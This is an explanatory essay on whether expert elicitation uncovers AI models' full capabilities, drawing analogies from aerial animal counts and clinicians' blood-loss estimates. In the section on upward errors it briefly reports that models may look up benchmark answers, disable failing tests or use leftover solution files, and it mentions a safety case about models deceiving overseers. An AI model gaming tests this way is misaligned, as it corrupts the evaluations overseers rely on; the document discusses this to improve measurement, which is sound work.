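# Does expert elicitation recover the hidden capabilities of AI models, or do evaluations still underestimate them?

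## What elicitation is and how a measurement can run low

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as repair faulty software, answer graduate-level biology questions or break into a computer network. Testers give the model a set of tasks and score its output. The score applies to the instructions, tools and time limit they used. With better instructions or more time, the same model might have scored higher. Elicitation is the work people do after training to bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model could reach and the score testers recorded. The open question is whether expert elicitation closes that gap.

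Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, as Carro, Mester and colleagues noted in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), so a wrong score can lead to a wrong decision. Underestimating a model is most dangerous when the low score is itself the evidence of safety. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases for AI would rely on inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it crosses none of a list of capability thresholds, and that other arguments would take over once models crossed them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes the view that testing can stop once a model is shown to lack dangerous capabilities,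 though the paper itself recommends further testing. If testers underestimated the model, an inability argument provides no other reason to think it is safe.

Some safety engineers doubt that such tests are enough to show that a model is safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's claim that test results could show that a model lacked the situational awareness and stealth it would need to deceive its overseers. The reviewers built a counter-case, drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, and argued that tests of outward behaviour alone cannot give the assurance that a high-stakes deployment requires.

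### How an agent evaluation runs

A language model on its own reads and writes text. An engineer turns it into an agent, which works through a task over many steps, by wrapping it in a scaffold. This program gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and records the work so far. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI developer Anthropic, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

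*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a typical setup. For software and mathematics tasks, the scaffold gave the model a command line and Python. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it in an isolated test environment, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This loop must end by the time the model uses up its token budget, which limits how much text, counted in word fragments, it may read and write in one attempt. A scorer then grades the result. For software it is a set of automatic tests, for a security exercise it may be a check that the model found a hidden string, and for open questions it is often a second language model. Because outputs vary from run to run, the team made five attempts at every task in each condition.

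Any of these parts can lower the score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an extreme case involving SecEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule) of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. SecEval limited output to five tokens, but the service that supplied OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected limits below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The scoring program searched these messages for the letters A to D, occasionally found one that matched the correct answer, and reported 0.3% accuracy. With a 16-token limit, the model scored 81.4%.

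Evaluators should soon notice that a score like 0.3% is wrong. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. A fault that turned 81% into 60% would be harder to catch, because 60% looks like an ordinary result. Scorers also make mistakes. In one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better outcome than the expected answer.

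Fixing faults of this kind is the humblest part of elicitation. The rest consists of giving the model more to work with. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists most of the common techniques, which run very roughly from cheap to dear as follows:

1. Rewriting the prompt, for instance to ask the model to break the task into parts. This takes some of a person's time and hardly any computing.
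2. Adding tools, such as a command line or access to the internet.
3. Building a better scaffold, which leads the model through drafts and revisions.
4. Paying for more computing while the model works, through a larger token budget or through many attempts from which the tester keeps the best.
5. Running several copies of the model that criticise one another's answers.
6. Fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on a small set of examples or rewards. It calls for suitable training data and for a level of access that many outside testers lack.

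A very long run can cost more than a small fine-tuning job, so the order is approximate. The AI Security Institute cites research in which techniques like these improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would have.

If a model solves a task 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The user benefits from those extra attempts only if they can tell which one worked, as someone trying passwords can. Otherwise, their chance of picking a correct answer is still 30%.

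### Bias and random error

Random error scatters measurements around an average, and its effect on that average shrinks as measurements accumulate. Bias shifts measurements in one direction on average, so repeating them doesn't remove it. Suppose ten observers each count the objects in a picture that contains 1,000, and each misses about 20%. Their counts might be 780, 824, 795, 761, 838, 806, 787, 842, 769 and 798, which average 800. These counts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 780 to 820, far below the true number. Adding a hundred observers with the same tendency would narrow the interval around 800 without moving it toward 1,000. Close agreement between observers therefore doesn't show that their counts are accurate.

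The same thing happens when testers run a model fifty times under a token limit that is too tight. They get a precise estimate of the model's performance under that limit, but an error bar based only on the spread between runs does not account for the possibility that every run fell short for the same reason.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of AI evaluation, put the distinction in the notation of classical test theory, the statistical theory behind many human exams. There an observed score φ is the sum of a true score θ and an error ε:

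φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and has nothing to do with ability, so the mean of many scores converges on the truth. Nearly all AI evaluations take this for granted when they report a plain average. For AI systems Jo and Wilson think a more realistic equation is

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

where x is the wording of the question, h stands for settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, and c is the surrounding context, including any standing instructions. The functions s, r and g are systematic shifts. In the counting example, the missing 200 is a term of this sort.

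Jo and Wilson argue more broadly that a score is an inference, and that anyone who reads it as a measure of capability already holds some theory of what capability is, stated or not. To show that the choice of theory matters, they analysed the answers of seven openly available models under four such theories. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but under a theory that accounts for the difficulty of each question, its estimated ability was lower on the task with easier questions. Jo and Wilson think even engineers who use benchmarks only as rough tools for quick iteration rely on a theory, because they have decided which variation counts as noise, and that they should state that decision.

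### Capability relative to a budget

Where the worry is misuse, the natural theory ties capability to somebody who wants a thing done and has limited means. Let B be that actor's budget, in money, skill and computing. Let S(e) be the expected score under an elicitation method e, meaning the average over endless repetitions, so that random error drops out. The model's capability for that actor is the best expected score within reach:

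C(B) = max S(e), over all methods e that cost no more than B

Suppose a model scores 30% with a plain prompt, 38% with a careful one, 55% with tools and a good scaffold, and 62% after fine-tuning. C(B) is 55% for an actor who can do everything except fine-tune the model, and 62% for one who can also fine-tune it. If the testers used the plain prompt (call it e₀), the elicitation gap, C(B) − S(e₀), is 25 points for the first actor and 32 for the second. McFadyen and colleagues similarly ask evaluators to report results as a curve over the amount of compute a model may use. Such a curve would help estimate both what almost anyone could achieve with little compute and what well-resourced actors could achieve with more.

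If the scores are valid and e₀ is one of the methods within budget B, the gap cannot be negative, because a maximum is never smaller than any of the values it is taken over. So the claim that evaluations underestimate models is true by definition as a claim about direction. Only the size of the gap is an empirical matter, and a gap of one point calls for very different decisions than a gap of fifty. Experiments can give only a lower bound on that size, because nobody can try every method within the budget and the best score found so far may fall short of C(B). *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) likewise describes a provider's own capability evaluation as a lower bound that a third party can exceed with a better scaffold, more computing or different hunches about the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it is a claim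 about a testing configuration.

Under other definitions, a score can be above or below a model's capability. In their demonstration, for example, Jo and Wilson treat capability as the average score over the natural ways of wording a question. If a model gets 40% with one common wording and 60% with another equally common one, its capability is 50% by their definition and 60% by the formula above. The average makes sense for choosing a model for ordinary customers, but the maximum is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do, since the attacker will use whichever wording works best.

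Even with the maximum, a reported score can be too high for three reasons. One is that the testers use more resources than the actor can. A laboratory that gives a model an enormous token budget and a month of engineering may record a score that a lone amateur could never reach, which makes the gap negative for that amateur.

Invalid successes, where the scorer records a success although the model has not done the task, are a more serious problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed bodies, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that models may look up a benchmark's answers online, disable the tests they are failing, or find a solution file left in the test environment.

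The remaining upward error is statistical. Testers never see S(e), only a noisy estimate of it for each method they try. If they try several methods and report the highest estimate, they will tend to pick one that scored well by chance, so the reported figure will tend to be too high even when all the methods are equally good. Testers can avoid this by choosing the method on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and written elicitation protocols guard against it. Both upward errors become more likely as effort grows, because every extra method is another chance to find a loophole or a fluke as well as a real improvement.

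### Red-teaming and the meaning of expertise

Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system to find out what people can make it do. It shares many techniques with elicitation but is used to answer a different question from a benchmark. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) probed more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft, and one of the lessons they drew was that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". Microsoft also notes that its red team attacks whole products, including everything built around the model, while benchmarks usually test the model alone.

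Suppose a team makes 500 attempts to get working attack code out of a model and succeeds once. A red team would report that the model can produce such code, while a benchmark would record a success rate of 0.2%. One valid success is enough to refute the claim that the model can't do it, but doesn't show how often the model succeeds or how much it helps. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do using an ordinary web search. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability, because the result depends on how hard and how cleverly the team looked.

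The result also depends on the skill of the people doing the elicitation. "Expertise" here can mean at least three things, which need not go together: experience, feedback training, and effort spent on one particular model. Experience is time spent doing a kind of work, whether or not the person ever learned the right answers. A biologist with twenty years in the laboratory can judge whether a model's instructions would work at the bench, but may not know which scaffold suits the model. An engineer who has spent a month reading one model's transcripts may know exactly where it tends to stop before finishing a task, without knowing any biology. The AI Security Institute makes a related distinction about malicious actors, who differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques and in the domain knowledge they need to write good prompts and assess the output. It also says that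 current elicitation methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, so what the engineer learned in that month may be of little use with the next model.

In feedback training, someone tells the observer the true value after each practice estimate. Once the ten observers who averaged 800 learned that the answer was 1,000, they could correct every later count by adding a quarter. Years of counting without hearing the answer would not teach them to do that. People who elicit AI models get only part of this feedback. They learn from each new score whether a change to the prompt or scaffold helped, but nobody can tell them C(B), so they do not learn how far below it they still are.

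## Counting animals from the air

Unlike people who test AI models, wildlife biologists can put a known number of decoys in a marsh, have an observer count them from an aircraft, and compare the count with the true number. Several of their experiments also recorded each observer's experience, so they directly test whether experience eliminates undercounting.

Managers depend on aerial counts, and a biased salmon count can badly distort estimates of how many fish a fishery may take (Jones, Heinl and Pahlke, *Aerial Counts*). But observers have little time to count carefully. *Errors in aerial survey count data* (Davis, Silverman and colleagues, 2022) describes surveys of the northern Gulf of Mexico in which observers flew at 110 knots (about 200 km/h), 61 metres up, and tried to identify and count every waterbird within 200 metres on either side of the flight path.

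### Animals missed and animals miscounted

An aerial count can be too low because the observer misses some animals entirely, which biologists call nondetection, or because the observer sees a flock but records too few animals in it, which is counting error.

Pearse, Gerard and colleagues (2008), in *Estimation and Correction of Visibility Bias in Aerial Surveys of Wintering Ducks*, measured separately how often an observer misses a whole group and how many birds the observer misses in the groups they do notice. They placed 81 groups of 1 to 100 duck decoys in Mississippi wetlands and had an observer who did not know the locations fly over them. The observer noticed 60 of the groups (74%) and counted, on average, 78% of the decoys in those groups. Overall, the observer recorded 1,427 of the 2,269 decoys (63%). That is more than the 58% expected from multiplying 74% by 78%, probably because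 the overlooked groups tended to be small.

Group size mattered most on open water. There the fitted probability of noticing a group of g decoys was

P = 1 / (1 + e^(0.837 − 0.129g))

which comes to about 45% for a group of 5 and 95% for a group of 30. In flooded woodland, size made little difference. Once the observer had noticed a group, neither its size nor its surroundings had a detectable effect on the share of decoys counted.

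Live animals are easy to miss too. In a trial with moose in four pens of 2.6 square kilometres each, experienced observers who had recently flown surveys saw an average of 68% of the moose. In the Gulf of Mexico, Davis and colleagues had two experienced observers on the same side of the aircraft record birds independently. About 36% of the records had no match from the other observer within ten seconds, and most of those were of single birds. Davis and colleagues call this a worst case because some birds flew off after the front observer saw them and before the rear observer could.

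Counting error has other causes. *Estimating Flock Size*, a U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service training guide, gives the example of spectacled eiders, whose males are whitish and females brown. The males stand out but the observer overlooks many of the females, so the flock seems smaller than an equally large flock of snow geese. Crowding, glare and the angle of view can also affect the estimate. The guide recommends learning what ten birds look like, then counting the flock in tens, and moving on to blocks of a hundred only after mastering tens.

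Many surveys can't distinguish animals that observers missed from animals they saw but miscounted. On Chaik Bay Creek in Southeast Alaska, biologists compared survey counts of pink salmon from 1992 to 1994 with an independent estimate, made by marking fish and seeing how many marked ones turned up later. On average, observers had counted between 25% and 68% of the salmon present. The shortfall could include both fish they never saw and fish they undercounted in dense schools. Research has concentrated on nondetection. Of the 102 papers on survey methods that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 78 dealt with it and only 27 with counting error.

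### Experience against a known total

The clearest negative result on whether experience improves estimates comes from *Accuracy and variation in estimates of large numbers of birds* (Frederick, Hylton and colleagues, 2003). Observers estimated the number of birds in a scale model of wading birds nesting densely among vegetation, as they would from an aircraft. The true numbers ranged from 200 to 6,000. Estimates averaged 29% below the truth, and the mean absolute error was 49%.

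High and low estimates offset each other in the first of these figures but not in the second. If one observer puts a colony of 1,000 at 400 and another puts it at 1,200, the errors are −60% and +20%, which average −20% but have a mean absolute value of 40%. In the model colony, overestimates must have added about 10 percentage points to the average error and underestimates must have subtracted about 39, because 10 − 39 = −29 and 10 + 39 = 49. The estimates were therefore scattered as well as biased, and correcting for the average error would have left much of the scatter.

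The size of an observer's errors did not depend on experience, fatigue, corrective lenses, the size of the colony or the size of the colonies the observer had just looked at. When Frederick and colleagues added up an individual's estimates over a "population" of colonies, the high and low estimates did not cancel out, so surveying more colonies would not have corrected the total.

Davis and colleagues also found no such effect in an online quiz. The 78 participants included trained aerial observers and biologists who had never counted from the air. Each saw 22 images of flocks of known size, for ten seconds per image. For flocks of 200 to 1,000 birds, answers ranged from 40% to 150% of the true number. Undercounting was the most common error and became more common as flocks grew. Accuracy was unrelated to how participants rated their experience, on a scale from none to expert, or to how confident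 they were in their counting.

The two studies disagree about flock size, since Frederick and colleagues found it had no effect. They agree about experience, but both tested only part of the job, because a person looking at a picture of a flock doesn't have to find the flock first. Jones and colleagues cite an Alaskan study from 1964 in which observers who knew a stream consistently counted its salmon more accurately than those who didn't, perhaps because they knew where fish lie. At Chaik Bay Creek, where salmon numbers were nearly equal in 1993 and 1994, the observers who flew in both years seem to have learned something between the two seasons. Experience may help people find animals more than it helps them judge how many there are.

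### Telling observers the right answer

In *Observer Variability in Estimating Numbers* (1982), Erwin tested whether feedback training makes observers more accurate. Nine professional wildlife biologists and managers estimated the number of ducks in 50 aerial photographs, ten a day for five days, and Erwin told them the correct number after each estimate. The flocks held between 40 and 3,100 birds, and the observers had 15 seconds to a minute per photograph. Three observers had never estimated bird numbers, three had done so for three seasons but not in the past three years, and three had done so within the past year.

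The table shows the average error per photograph for each group of three, treating overcounts and undercounts alike. The group averages are calculated from Erwin's daily figures for each observer.

| Experience | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 17% | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Past | 22% | 22% | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Recent | 23% | 22% | 35% | 26% | 21% |

Erwin concluded that the feedback helped little. Only one of the nine observers did best on the fifth day, and neither the differences between days nor those between experience groups were statistically significant. But with three people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 77% or more, so it would have missed most effects of practical interest.

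The figures are consistent with a quick benefit to beginners. All three became more accurate between the first and second days, and their average error fell by nearly half. In a second experiment, three other beginners estimated 20 of the photographs without feedback, and their average errors were 35%, 45% and 53%. The three recently experienced observers, also without feedback, had errors of 24%, 29% and 34%. So experience seemed to help when observers got no feedback, contrary to what Frederick and colleagues found. The evidence is thin, however. Every experienced observer beat every beginner, which is the strongest result possible with three people in each group, but chance alone would produce it one time in twenty.

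For the experienced observers, feedback was a mixed blessing. When they went through the same 20 photographs again a week later, this time hearing the answers, one improved and one showed no significant change. The third did worse and now overcounted by a statistically significant margin. (Clinicians who estimate blood loss by eye provide a larger test of feedback training.)

The totals were much more accurate than the single estimates. Individual observers were off by 15% to 34% on an average photograph, but when Erwin added up each observer's estimates for all 50, eight of the nine totals came within 10% of the true number, because high and low estimates largely cancelled. This is encouraging for a regional census, where the total matters more than any one flock, but these observers were told the correct number after every photograph. The beginners who were not told it undercounted 59 of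 60 photographs, so their errors could hardly cancel. The ducks were also easier to count than a colony in vegetation, because they showed clearly against open water.

### Correction factors

If observers record 71% of the birds on average, as in the model colony, the simplest correction is to divide every count by 0.71. A count of 710 then becomes 1,000.

This correction works only if the shortfall is about the same every time. Suppose one observer records 90% of the birds and another 52%, an average of 71%. For a colony of 1,000, correcting by that average turns the first observer's 900 into 1,268 and the second's 520 into 732. The two corrected counts average 1,000, but each is off by about 27%, and the first observer's count is less accurate than before. At Chaik Bay Creek, the observer averages of 25% and 68% would require correction factors of 4.0 and 1.5.

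The right factor may also depend on how many animals there are. Jones and colleagues say that salmon counts become less accurate as the fish become more numerous, and recommend a curve instead of a single multiplier. Psychologists have described number estimates with such a curve, R = kSᵃ, where S is the true number, R is the estimate and k and a are constants. Erwin reports that a was near 0.85 in several laboratory studies, though mostly for numbers below 300. If k were 2 and the formula held for larger numbers, people would estimate 100 animals as 100, 1,000 as about 710 and 10,000 as about 5,000. Multiplying these estimates by 1.41 would correct the second, but would raise the first to 141 and the third to only about 7,100.

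The correction factor also changes with conditions. In the Gulf surveys, the second observer had no match for 20% of records in the western half and 58% in the eastern half. One observer's records matched 82% of the time in one winter, 61% the next summer and 80% the winter after. Davis and colleagues concluded that they would need a separate correction for each region, survey and observer, and probably for different visibility conditions too.

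Pearse and colleagues used a more careful correction. They divided each count by the share of decoys their observer counted in a noticed group, then by the probability of noticing such a group. In their example, an observer who counts 80% of the birds in a noticed group and notices half of such groups reports 5 ducks, which gives a corrected count of 5 ÷ 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 12.5. For a January 2004 survey by the same observer as in the decoy experiment, the method raised the estimate of wintering ducks in western Mississippi by 39%, from 264,623 to 368,323. The standard error also rose, from 22,656 to 36,269, because the correction rests on a limited experiment. The method assumes that the observer notices and counts live ducks at the same rates as decoys. Decoys are easier to see because they are larger than ducks, but they don't move, which may make them harder to notice.

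Local corrections can work very well. In one study of pink salmon, biologists counted the fish passing through weirs, which are barriers built across a creek. They also adjusted aerial counts for observer efficiency and for how long salmon live in the stream, using values worked out for each creek and year. These adjusted estimates came within 10% of the weir counts on average, while the usual method gave less than half the weir counts. Most creeks have no weir, and one year's values may not suit the next.

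A constant bias does little harm to estimates of a population's trend. If an observer always records 71% of the birds, a fall from 1,000 to 900 appears as a fall from 710 to 639, which is still 10%. But if a new observer who records 90% takes over in the second year, the second count is 810 and the population appears to have grown by 14%. In *Reliability of animal counts and implications for the interpretation of trends*, Vallecillo, Gauthier‐Clerc and colleagues (2021) gave 24 experienced observers 120 simulated counts each, then used their errors to simulate 25 years of surveys of a declining population. Changing observers over the years made the decline harder to detect and its rate harder to estimate. One response is to convert one observer's counts to another's scale, as Zhang, Adkison and colleagues did in *Observer Calibration Problem in Aerial Surveys of Pink Salmon* for pairs of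 observers who had looked at the same salmon. This makes the counts comparable but keeps any bias in the reference observer's counts.

### Photographs and drones

People have time to count every animal in a photograph instead of estimating the flock's size at a glance. In the model colony, counts from photographs were significantly more accurate than the observers' estimates, and the Fish and Wildlife Service suggests photographing flocks of thousands of birds.

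Hodgson, Mott and colleagues (2018), in *Drones count wildlife more accurately and precisely than humans*, compared counts from drone photographs with counts made on the ground. They laid out ten replica seabird colonies on an Australian beach, each with 463 to 1,017 plastic ducks. Ecologists experienced in counting birds used telescopes or binoculars from 37.5 metres away. Other people, only one of whom had experience of counting seabird colonies from the ground, marked each bird in the drone photographs on a screen and checked their work at different levels of zoom. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 43% to 96% smaller for the photograph counts than for the ground counts, depending on the drone's height.

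Here a better view and more time helped more than experience. The study compared drones with people on the beach, so it does not show how much drones would improve on observers in aircraft. The decoys also lay in the open, and a camera cannot photograph a duck under a tree or a fish in muddy water. Davis and colleagues warn that people reviewing images still miss animals, miscount them and confuse species. Drones also cover large areas more slowly than crewed aircraft.

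### Two independent observers

Two people who survey the same area can estimate how many animals both of them missed, without knowing the true number. Let n₁ be the number the first observer saw, n₂ the number the second saw, and m the number that both saw. The estimated population is

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose there are 1,000 animals. The first observer sees 700. The second sees 600, including 420 of the first observer's 700, or 60%. If those 700 are a fair sample of the population, the second observer saw 60% of all the animals. Since the second observer saw 600, the total is 1,000. The formula gives the same answer: 700 × 600 / 420 = 1,000. The two observers saw 880 different animals, so the estimate includes 120 that neither saw.

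Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 animals are under trees, where nobody in the aircraft can see them. The observers find the same shares of the remaining 800 as before, so the first sees 560, the second sees 480, and both see 336. The estimate is 560 × 480 / 336 = 800. The hidden animals affect none of the three counts, so nobody could tell from the data that they exist. Adding a third or fourth observer in the same aircraft would still give an estimate of 800.

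The estimate can be low even when every animal is visible, if some are harder for both observers to spot. If each observer has a 90% chance of seeing any of 500 conspicuous animals and a 30% chance of seeing any of 500 drab ones, each sees 600. Both see 405 of the conspicuous animals and 45 of the drab ones, so the overlap is 450. The formula again gives 800 (600 × 600 / 450), although there are 1,000 animals. The overlap is large because both observers found the easy animals, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate. Two teams with the same habits in testing an AI model could likewise agree because both found the capabilities that are easy to find.

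Matching the observers' lists is also difficult. If the observers in the first example recognise only 350 of their 420 shared animals as the same ones, the estimate rises to 1,200. In the Gulf surveys, the aircraft and the birds moved too fast for observers to agree during the flight on which sightings they shared, so Davis and colleagues had to match records afterwards by time. The formula also doesn't correct errors in judging a flock's size. If both observers see a flock of 1,000 and each records 700, comparing their counts doesn't reveal the error. More complex models can estimate both counting error and nondetection, but they need two observers, repeated counts of the groups and the distance to each group.

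Few studies correct for both the animals an observer overlooked and the animals nobody could have seen, although the second group may be much larger. To measure the second group, biologists need animals they know are present without having to see them, such as ones fitted with radio transmitters. They can then fly the survey and count how many of those animals the observers find.

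## Estimating blood loss by eye

Doctors, nurses and paramedics often estimate by eye how many millilitres of blood a patient has lost, whether it is in a suction canister, in soaked gauze or on the floor. Researchers can test them much as biologists test aerial observers, by setting out a known amount and comparing it with the estimates. Several teams also trained the staff and tested them again, which allows a more direct comparison of experience with training.

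A low estimate is dangerous because other signs of blood loss may appear late. Ponterio, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) report in *Multidisciplinary Programed Learning Simulation to Improve Visual Blood Loss Estimation for Obstetric Trauma Scenarios* that a pregnant woman, who has extra plasma, may not go into shock until she has lost 30 to 35% of her blood, compared with 15% for someone who isn't pregnant. Staff who wait for her pulse and blood pressure to change may not act until she is critically ill. Townend and Byers (2018) warn in *Visual estimation of blood loss by UK pre-hospital clinicians* that many injured patients lose over 40% of their blood without showing the changes that ambulance crews learn to expect. An estimate that is too high can lead to a transfusion the patient doesn't need.

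### Before and after training

Al-Kadri, Dahlawi and colleagues tested 94 nurses and 29 doctors at a hospital in Riyadh (*Effect of education and clinical assessment on the accuracy of post partum blood loss estimation*, 2014). They set up ten stations with 200 to 2,000 ml of artificial blood on pads, sheets, basins and the floor. Participants had one minute at each station to estimate the volume.

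In the first phase, participants looked and wrote down an estimate. Over the next two months they all attended teaching sessions with pictures, examples and practice on simulated blood. In the second phase they judged the same ten volumes in a different order. The third phase added a short case summary to each station, with details such as the mother's haemoglobin on admission and any complications. Al-Kadri and colleagues withheld the correct volumes for the test stations throughout, so participants couldn't memorise the answers.

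The ten stations held 6,925 ml in total. Before training, participants' estimates added up to about 2,400 ml too little on average, a shortfall of 35%. After training the shortfall was 514 ml (7%), and on a third attempt, with the case summaries, it was 317 ml (5%). The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the test. But the third attempt improved the estimates only slightly, even with the extra information, which suggests that repetition was not the main cause.

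The next table compares the average error, in millilitres, of staff with less than ten years' experience and staff with ten or more, at five of the ten stations. Negative numbers are underestimates. P is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large between the two groups.

| True volume | Before training: under 10 years | Before training: 10 years or more | P | After training: under 10 years | After training: 10 years or more | P |
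|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 ml | −32 | +19 | 0.10 | +68 | +63 | 0.85 |
| 500 ml | −152 | −79 | 0.30 | −58 | −40 | 0.79 |
| 700 ml | −268 | −226 | 0.43 | +9 | −106 | 0.04 |
| 1,050 ml | −476 | −347 | 0.30 | −133 | −236 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 ml | −1,032 | −652 | 0.01 | −290 | −272 | 0.92 |

Before training, experience made a significant difference only at 2,000 ml, and the more experienced staff still missed about a third of the blood at that volume. One such result among ten comparisons is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce at least one P value of 0.01 or lower about 10% of the time.

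Experience may still have helped a little. Before training, the more experienced group's average was closer to the true volume at all ten stations, though these are not ten independent results because the same people judged every station. Across all stations combined, the less experienced staff underestimated the total volume by 41% and the more experienced staff by 30%. After training, the figures were 6% and 11%. Ten years of work seems to have reduced the error by roughly 11 percentage points, while training reduced the less experienced group's error by 35.

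Training also raised estimates that were already about right. At 225 ml, participants' average estimate was 5 ml too low before training and 60 ml too high after it. Their average estimates at 200 and 250 ml also went from too low to too high. A single correction factor for animal counts likewise raises counts that were already about right.

At the 2,000 ml station, training cut the average underestimate from 796 to 227 ml, but individual estimates remained widely scattered, with a standard deviation of 730 ml before training and 823 ml after. A trained participant one standard deviation below the average would have estimated the loss at about 950 ml. Training removed most of the bias at this station but did not reduce the random error, which matters because a patient's treatment may depend on one person's estimate.

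### Years of experience

Most of the other studies found that years of experience made little difference. Townend and Byers showed 104 clinicians from UK ambulance and helicopter services photographs and videos of eight staged scenes. For a leg injury with 1,400 ml of blood on grass and clothing, the median estimate was 500 ml, and 94 of the 104 estimates were too low. Nine in ten participants came within 20% of the true volume in three or fewer of the eight scenes. Role, experience and training had no discernible effect. However, only 15 participants had less than five years' experience and only 15 had received training, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of either.

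Ponterio and colleagues had a more even split. They tested 88 people at a New York hospital, from medical students to senior surgeons, on 13 stations holding 30 to 2,000 ml. Counting both overestimates and underestimates, the average error was 62% for people with five years' experience or less and also for those with more than ten.

Experience may affect confidence more than accuracy. MDedge's *Surgeons commonly off the mark in estimating blood loss* describes a small simulation in which experienced operating-room staff were more confident than their colleagues but no more accurate. In *The Influence of Gender and Professional Background* (Niederer, Bader and colleagues, 2026), 50 physicians in Graz, Austria, had 15 seconds to judge each of four scenes. Their confidence did not predict their accuracy overall, and more confident men made larger errors than less confident men.

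Years of experience had no significant association with accuracy in Graz either, but specialty did. Gynaecologists made smaller errors than anaesthetists. Niederer and colleagues suggest that gynaecologists learn from seeing a lot of bleeding during operations, while anaesthetists normally rely on vital signs and laboratory results, which the simulation left out. If so, accuracy may depend on the kind of work people do.

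In a systematic review, *Comparison of common perioperative blood loss estimation techniques*, Gerdessen, Meybohm and colleagues (2020) found 48 studies of visual estimation, with conflicting results on whether professional experience improves it. They concluded that visual estimates are inaccurate whatever the clinician's specialty, experience or education. Many of the studies they reviewed on measuring blood loss had no validated measure of the true loss and compared one inaccurate method with another, which would make an effect of experience hard to detect.

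### Which volumes come out too low

Researchers disagree about the direction of the error. Ponterio and colleagues write that most studies find overestimates at small volumes and underestimates at large ones. Niederer and colleagues describe underestimates at small volumes and overestimates at large ones as the familiar pattern, and found it in their own data. Cumming and Martinez-Taboada surveyed veterinary anaesthesia staff online for *Blood Loss Estimation in Small Animals and Assessment of a Pictorial Tool* (2020) and found that they underestimated volumes that doctors would consider small.

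The table below shows some of these results before any training. The figures for Townend and Byers and for Cumming and Martinez-Taboada are median errors, and the other percentages are averages.

| Study | Smaller volumes | Larger volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Kadri and colleagues | 200 to 250 ml: 2 to 32% low | 2,000 ml: 40% low |
| Townend and Byers | 50 ml: 200% high; 300 ml: 125% high | 1,400 ml: 64% low |
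| Ponterio and colleagues | 30 ml: 76% high; 60 ml: 31% low | 1,000 ml: 46% high; 1,500 ml: 60% low |
| Niederer and colleagues | 438 ml: mostly low | 1,014 ml: often high |
| Cumming and Martinez-Taboada | 57 to 109 ml: 5 to 65% low | Not tested |

The studies disagree partly about what counts as small, since the smallest volume in Graz was almost nine times the 50 ml that ambulance crews badly overestimated. Surroundings also affect estimates. When Townend and Byers showed the same 250 ml pool on three floors, the median estimate was correct on light carpet, 20% low on white linoleum and 40% low on dark, deep-pile carpet. They suspect that a stabbing scene drew high estimates because it looked violent, and that clothing and other absorbent surfaces hid much of the blood from the leg injury. In the New York test, participants overestimated 1,000 ml and underestimated 1,500 ml, so volume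 alone cannot explain the direction of the error.

The large underestimates at 1,400 to 2,000 ml are the most worrying results, because those patients are in the most danger.

### Training against known answers

Ponterio and colleagues came closest to feedback training. After participants had judged all 13 stations, they returned to each one and found a card with the correct volume, next to an object of known volume for comparison. The instructors then led a discussion of about fifty minutes, going over the answers and teaching estimation techniques.

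The researchers looked at the hospital's real caesarean deliveries instead of repeating the simulation. The average error in staff estimates fell from 47% in the two months before the training (179 deliveries) to 31% in the two months after it (193 deliveries). The staff did not know that anyone was tracking their estimates. However, the researchers calculated the true loss from the fall in the mother's haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) rather than measuring it directly, and Gerdessen and colleagues found that formulas for calculating blood loss tend to overestimate it. The comparison also excluded emergency caesareans and women who received a transfusion, so it doesn't show whether estimates improved for the most severe bleeding.

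In ordinary work, clinicians seldom find out how much blood was actually lost, which may be why years of practice improve their estimates so little. People who elicit AI models' capabilities never learn a model's true capability. Estimating blood loss is a distant analogy, but it gives some reason not to treat a tester's long experience as evidence that their results are accurate.

The benefits of training can fade. Salud Equitativa's *Skill in estimating blood loss declines 9 months after Web-based training* (2012) summarises a study of 141 labour and delivery staff who took an online course. They underestimated blood loss by 48% before the course and by 13.5% immediately after it. Nine months later, the 52 who took another test underestimated it by 35%, so about three-fifths of the improvement had gone. Neither profession nor length of experience made a significant difference to their accuracy.

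Accuracy had not declined at three of the five stations. The researchers thought this might be because the course had taught specific facts, including how much blood a saturated surgical sponge holds and a rule for estimating blood in a bed. Such a rule may be easier to remember than a general sense of volume.

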